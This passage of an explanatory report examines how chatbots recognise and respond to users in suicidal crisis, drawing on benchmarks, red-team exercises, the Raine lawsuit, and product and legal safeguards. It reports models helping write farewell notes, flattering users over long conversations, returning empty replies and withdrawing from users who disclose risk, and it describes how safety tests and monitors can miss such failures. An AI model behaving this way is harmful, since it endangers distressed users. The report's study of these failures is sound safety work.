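The most detailed evidence on failures to act comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). It appears to be the research that Nix covered in TIME that October, in which chatbots recognised distress but often failed to refer users to help. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, nearly all with either one or three user messages. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist of things a good reply should do, and a clinician revised and extended it to about ten items.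 Three other language models judged the final replies of 25 chatbot models against the checklists. These judges agreed with individual clinicians (κ = 0.73) slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64).

Rein and colleagues counted a crisis as recognised if the reply met every item about identifying it. The models recognised the crisis in 36,337 conversations, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) the reply missed at least one item about resources, such as the particular crisis service or safety step the clinician had wanted. The best model missed at least one resource item in 15.9% of the conversations it recognised, and the worst in 69.6%.

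The researchers looked closely at 200 of the conversations with a missing item. In 94.5% of them, the model offered some route to human help, including 12.5% where it did so only before the final reply. In 77%, it named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised, and none in the final reply in about 6%. TIME's headline finding is therefore accurate only if it includes referrals that were incomplete or too general.

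Recognition was also less reliable than the headline suggests. Models met all the identification items in about 68% of roughly 53,500 replies (713 usable conversations, 25 models and three runs each). Some of the other 32% probably weren't failures to recognize distress, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the user's distress or can show understanding without doing so. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, met only 20% of the identification items, compared with 82.5% for the median model.

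Rein and colleagues tested the models without the apps around them. A helpline banner in the app would have supplied some of what the replies lacked, but it couldn't have calmed the user down, and the median model met only 46% of the items on calming the user. Replies were also hardly better when the user was closer to acting, with scores ranging only from 70.0% for users who were planning suicide or self-harm to 71.9% for those already acting.

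The researchers showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that met an item they had missed on the clinicians' checklist. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify which reply met the item when told what it was, but did not judge that reply the better one to send. This happened most often when the missing item was about resources. The result suggests that developers could fix many of these failures by changing what the models are trained to prefer, though the checklists may sometimes require more than a good reply needs. Longer replies also scored higher, and the top model wrote more than twice as much as the median one.

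The study also found that one model's safety filter reacted to the wrong signal, returning empty replies to agitated users far more often than to users planning suicide. Replies were empty in 7.5% of all conversations, but in 34.2% of those classed as showing an escalation pattern and only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A safety test that counts only harmful replies would score every empty reply as a success.

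### Long conversations and requests for practical help

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real chats, which made the simulated users more realistic. Axios reported in August 2026 that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been clear.

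Transluce also found that individual replies increasingly contain both helpful and harmful content. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support but still write the farewell note. A test or monitor that checks only for a helpline number would count that reply as a success.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes similar results from Mpathic, a company in Seattle. Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role plays about suicide that 50 licensed clinicians had designed, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the signs of risk were subtle or built up slowly.

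Models can behave much worse in longer conversations. In a separate exercise, Rein and colleagues asked trained testers to provoke bad behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, over about 40 exchanges. The testers recorded a violation in 18 of 20 conversations, most often flattery or excessive agreement. Ordinary users would see fewer violations because the testers were trying to cause them, and the exercise covered only one model.

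Few tests cover the complete products, with their banners and age settings. One such test, described in Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, used teenage test accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, with parental controls switched on where they existed. The products did better when a short conversation mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly, but they often missed subtle or gradually developing signs of conditions such as eating disorders and schizophrenia. The testers could see only what appeared on the screen, so, like the ChatGPT Health team, they had trouble working out which part of a product had failed.

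### Moderation records in Raine v. OpenAI

The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that a monitor detected Adam Raine's crisis many times and nobody acted on it. Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and uploaded image a probability score for self-harm and other categories. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

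If these figures are right, the monitor's sensitivity to single messages was not the main problem. Even with a threshold of 90%, OpenAI would have had 23 chances to respond. It could also have counted flags. A rule requiring human review after ten flagged messages in a week would have been triggered by April at the latest.

The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations, although ChatGPT could refuse requests for copyrighted text and for images of public figures. The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes suggested seeking help or gave crisis resources, but alleges that it then continued the conversation and gave harmful information.

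The complaint also describes an apparent detection failure hours before Adam's death, when he uploaded a photograph that showed preparations for suicide and the Moderation API scored it at 0% for self-harm. A classifier given only the image may identify just an ordinary object, but one that also had the earlier messages could have recognised its significance. The primary model had those messages, and the family quotes a reply in which ChatGPT told Adam that it knew what he was asking. On this account, the primary model detected the danger that the image classifier missed, but responded harmfully.

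It is unclear how the family's lawyers obtained the scores. The complaint presents them as something OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but the paragraphs listing them give no source. Anyone with the transcripts could produce similar scores later, because outside developers can use the Moderation API. If the lawyers did that, the scores would show what the software could have detected, but not what OpenAI's systems flagged at the time. The difference could matter a great deal in deciding what the company knew.

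OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also listed misuse or improper use of ChatGPT as a possible cause, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

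OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually check more of both sides' claims.

The 377 flags and the 100 referrals are compatible, because a chatbot can repeatedly refer someone to a helpline while a monitor keeps flagging the conversation. If both counts are right, another automatic banner would probably have added little. The main question is then what a company should do when a user has already received the same advice dozens of times.

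No court appears to have ruled on the Raine family's claims about the moderation records. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

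## What follows a flag and what the law requires

When a monitor flags Dana's remark, the operator can show her a helpline banner, change the chatbot's reply, have a person read the conversation, or contact someone who can reach her. The operator needs to be more certain before taking a more intrusive action.

| Action | Benefit sought | Harm of a false alarm | Evidence of effect in chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
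| Helpline banner | The user learns where to find help | Brief annoyance | No published trial found |
| New instructions to the primary model | The reply asks about safety and offers help | An awkward or overcautious reply | Better replies in simulated conversations |
| Switch to another model | A more careful reply | A delay and a sudden change of tone | Tests compare models, not the effect of switching |
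| Human review | Fewer false alarms lead to stronger action | A stranger reads a private conversation | No published results found |
| Message to a chosen contact or parent | Someone who knows the user checks in | A secret comes out, and trust may suffer | No published results found |
| Call to emergency services | Help arrives in person | An unneeded and frightening visit, perhaps from the police | No published results found |

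According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, studies consistently show that crisis counselling reduces distress. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users similar reassurance. These findings are a good reason to offer a helpline, but they don't show how many people contact one after seeing a banner. Operators could count clicks, but the count would include some people who never call and miss those who dial the number without clicking.

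The closest evidence is a 2019 randomised trial on the peer-support app run by Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock gave some users whose posts suggested a crisis a short exercise about what might stop them from contacting a crisis service. These users were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service than users who received the ordinary referral. This suggests that a banner with only a phone number may not be the best option, though the trial relied on self-reports and doesn't show how well the ordinary referral worked.

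There is better evidence for changing the primary model's instructions, from simulations by Areias and colleagues, but it covers only the quality of replies. One instruction could be to help the user reach other people. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), a clinician named Whiteside said chatbots should act less like therapists and "more like bridges" to human support.

An operator can also send the flagged message to a different model. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would do this for some sensitive conversations, using a model that reasons before it answers. ChatGPT switches models for individual messages, so the usual model can return later. Switching could help considerably when the usual model is much worse than its replacement. But the replacement has to continue from what the first model wrote, and Claude Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course when Anthropic had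 it take over from a model that may have been too agreeable. A user attached to the first model may also feel that someone else has taken over.

Calling emergency services is the hardest action for a chatbot company to justify, because the company has only the text of the conversation and may not know where the user is. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A helpline counsellor can ask questions before deciding whether to call them. According to OpenAI's help page, crisis lines may involve emergency services when someone is in immediate, clear danger, but counsellors try to work with the person first.

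### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact in May 2026. It lets adult ChatGPT users choose someone for the company to notify if they seem to be in serious danger of harming themselves. Suppose Dana chooses her sister:

1. Dana adds her sister in ChatGPT's settings. She can name only one person, who must also be an adult.
2. Her sister receives an invitation that explains the role. The feature becomes active only if she accepts within a week.
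3. Months later, OpenAI's automated monitor detects that Dana may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells Dana that it may notify her sister. It also encourages Dana to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, Dana's sister receives a short email, text message or app notification. It tells her that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check in, and links to expert advice on how to talk about it.

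The notification includes no chat details or transcripts. This protects Dana's privacy, but her sister can't tell whether to call tonight or drive over immediately. Dana can change or remove her contact at any time, and her sister can withdraw.

Reviewing every case before sending a notification should prevent many false alarms, though OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. The review also takes time, and an hour could be too long for someone about to act, even though it is much shorter than the nine hours that Cerebral's patients once waited for a reply. Dana may get help sooner if she follows ChatGPT's suggestion to contact her sister, which arrives before the review.

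Telling Dana first lets her explain things in her own words, but it could also lead her to stop talking or remove her sister as a contact. A secret notification would avoid this but would probably feel like a betrayal when Dana found out.

Trusted Contact can help only people who have set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 2% of them had an active contact, the feature could reach at most 24,000 people a week.

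### Parental alerts and Claude's banner

Trusted Contact extends the alerts that OpenAI already offered to parents with a linked teenage account. Both involve human review, but an adult can choose a friend instead of a relative, while a teenager's alert goes to a parent. This is a serious drawback if the teenager fears that parent or if conflict at home is part of the crisis. A reviewer may have no way to know this from a few messages.

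Anthropic takes a much less intrusive approach with Claude. Its banner offers helplines and a link to Koko's safety plan tool. A safety plan is a short guide that lists a person's warning signs, what helps them cope, people they can contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Making one takes about five minutes and requires no account. Anthropic recommends making the plan when the person feels a little steadier, and directs anyone in immediate crisis to a helpline or emergency services.

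| | Who outside the company learns of the concern | Human review before action | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | One adult chosen by the user | Yes | Whether to name a contact, and whom |
| Parental alerts | A parent | Yes | Little, once the accounts are linked and alerts are on |
| Switching models | Nobody | No | Little, since the switch is automatic |
| Claude's banner | Nobody, unless the user seeks help | No | Whether to use the resources or dismiss them |

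Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines or to Koko, and using the resources does not affect a user's account. The company would rather show the banner to some people who don't need it than miss someone who could use help.

After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. The pause spares a novelist from seeing it after every paragraph. But if Dana dismisses the banner at nine and writes at ten that she now has a plan, she won't see another one. Claude, the primary model, may still give crisis resources in its replies, so during those two hours Dana depends on it to recognise that the danger has grown. The operator could reduce this risk by letting a much higher score override the pause.

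### Whether intervention can silence people

A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take a scripted referral as a sign that the chatbot wants the conversation to end. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested whether a chatbot withdraws as a user reveals more risk. They recruited 40 mental health professionals and three trainees to play five invented clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event, one per message and in an order that differed between clients. The participants put each message in their own words and then assessed the reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model released in 2025.

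Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the user to keep talking about the problem. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first turn to 0.8% at the seventh (95% interval 0.1% to 3.5%). The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies.

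Judd and colleagues argue that such replies could feel like abandonment and discourage people from seeking help again. They cite research in which asking about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts, and a review in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. If the same is true of chatbots, changing the subject to protect the user may instead harm them.

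The study doesn't establish that risk caused the withdrawal. Each new message added a risk factor, so the conversation got longer as the risks accumulated. The model might invite less discussion in any long conversation, and the researchers had no harmless conversations for comparison. They also tested only one model, with abilities similar to GPT-4o mini, and newer models may behave differently. They did not measure how people who were suicidal felt about the model's replies.

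A separate monitor partly solves this problem, because the app can display a helpline while the primary model continues the conversation. Anthropic designed Claude to remain supportive when users express distress, but OLMo-2-32b withdrew even without instructions from a monitor. Adding a banner to such a model would put a helpline beside a dismissive reply. The developer would also have to change the model's training or instructions so that it asks questions and stays in the conversation.

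A banner beside the reply also doesn't answer the objection to surveillance. Judd and colleagues note that people often turn to chatbots because they seem private and free of stigma. Some may say less if they know a reviewer could read their messages or a parent could be alerted. Suppose 1,000 users would disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and a monitor would catch 900 of them. If 200 of the users say nothing because they fear alerts, even a perfect monitor can catch only 800. No published study appears to have measured how many people stay silent because of alerts, so an operator can't tell whether a better monitor would make up for the loss.

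Strict rules could push people toward places with less support and oversight. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that fear of lawsuits will lead companies to limit useful features, as social media companies have restricted discussion of suicide. The argument is plausible, but it depends on companies responding to legal risk by restricting conversations instead of improving their chatbots. A law that requires a referral still allows the chatbot to continue the conversation.

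### What US state laws require

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven US states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Many of the laws apply to companion chatbots, which can carry on a human-like relationship over repeated conversations. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that California's definition may also cover general assistants, even if companionship is not their main purpose.

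New York's law came into force first, in November 2025. The New York Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm. When the companion detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 lifeline. The section does not require providers to report results.

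California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and to refer users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, they must report each year on their protocols and on how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The state will publish data from these reports, which must not contain personal information. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

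Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires evidence-based methods to detect anything a user writes that "clearly indicat[es]" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these rules.

| Law | What the operator must detect | Required standard | What the operator must report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm | Reasonable efforts | Nothing under the detection section | 5 November 2025 |
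| California SB 243 | Expressions of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation | Protocol online, and yearly referral counts to the state from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Evidence-based methods | Protocol and yearly referral counts online | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Reasonable methods | Protocol and yearly referral counts online | 1 January 2027 |
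| Connecticut SB 5 | Clear signs of suicide risk, self-harm or imminent violence | Evidence-based methods | Protocol online | 1 January 2027 |

New York's starting date comes from New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the neighbouring section of the same law. Nebraska's law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A Tennessee law that took effect in July 2026 prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

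Small differences in the laws' wording could matter a great deal. A monitor that misses many hints might still comply with Connecticut's law, which covers only clear signs of risk. Oregon's law also covers intent, which may require an operator to look beyond what a user says outright. California's law requires operators to "measure" suicidal ideation, a term that fits a clinical questionnaire better than a classifier that reads whatever the user writes.

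Oregon and Connecticut also have rules for when a referral doesn't work. In Oregon, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts or intent, an operator must use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention." Gluck notes that the law does not define that term, so it is unclear whether another helpline number would be enough. Connecticut requires a referral to mental health services, consistent with clinical best practices, if a user shows a further sign of risk after a referral. These rules address the situation alleged in the Raine case, where a user repeatedly received the same advice.

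Connecticut's law generally exempts a company that supplies a model to someone else and does not alone decide how the model reaches users. So a startup that builds a companion on another company's model would normally need its own detection protocol.

Regulators will learn little from the referral counts about whether monitors work. A monitor as accurate as Verily's filter, checking a million messages of which 500 are crises, would raise 8,491 flags, 495 of them correct. If it missed every crisis but raised the same false alarms, it would still raise 7,996 flags, only 6% fewer. Display rules also affect the count. An app that pauses its banner for two hours will report fewer referrals than one that shows it after every flagged message, even if their monitors are identical. Regulators would learn much more from sensitivity and false-positive rates that clinicians had checked on a random sample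 of conversations.

### China's duty to contact someone

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, go further than the five state laws. The law firm City-Yuwa translated them into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must ask users at registration for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

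China's rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, which excludes services such as ordinary customer service and question answering. A provider must assess its safety measures before launch and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies and handles users in extreme situations. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum fine for violations that harm someone's life or health as 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.

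An earlier draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final rules do not mention a human takeover, but they still require providers to contact someone, which can also reveal what the user said in private. They do not require human review first. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, by comparison, is voluntary and includes a review before every notification.

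### The dispute over "evidence-based" detection

In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Wrigley and Hanson (2026) argue that lawmakers are asking for a detection method that does not yet exist. They know of no scalable and highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting whether someone intends self-harm or suicide outside strict clinical settings. Brief surveys throughout the day can track people's thoughts, but only if users answer them. Experts also disagree about which signals best predict danger.

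In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. An operator that misses such remarks will also leave them out of its referral count. None of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, and operators can't be sure what evidence a regulator or court will accept.

The privacy problem may be harder to solve. A monitor has to infer something about a user's mental health to detect risk. Washington and Connecticut require chatbot operators to detect self-harm, but their privacy laws restrict the use of inferred health data. Some of the context a monitor needs to learn from clinical records may also make patients easier to identify, so developers may lose it when they remove identifying details. If people who use AI for mental health support refuse or withdraw consent, the training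 data may leave out the users the monitor is meant to protect.

The laws mostly require operators to detect what users express, while Wrigley and Hanson's strongest claim is about predicting intent. Purpose-built monitors detect direct statements fairly well, and developers can test them against clinicians' labels. Wrigley and Hanson are right that nobody has validated a monitor for every kind of suicidal disclosure in ordinary chat, but a regulator could reasonably accept a published test of this kind as evidence if it covered indirect messages and users like the operator's own.

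The privacy conflict also depends on what the operator stores. A referral count needs only a running total, with no names or transcripts. Checking a monitor's accuracy is harder because someone has to read real conversations, but an operator could ask users for permission, as Ash's operator did. Wrigley and Hanson suggest human review of cases that models may miss, and clearer legal protection for operators that try to balance safety and privacy.

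In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association asks Congress to require all chatbots to reliably identify suicidal thoughts and risks of self-harm and to provide immediate referrals. One argument for such a law is that, without it, companies decide for themselves whether to have a monitor. Requiring companies to publish their crisis protocols also lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what its app does.

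A mandate is easiest to defend when it requires a referral, because even a monitor that misses many hints will direct some people to help. A law that required companies to call a relative after every flag would be much harder to justify. If 6% of flags were real, as in the example with Verily's filter, about 16 families would get a false alarm for each one that got a real warning.
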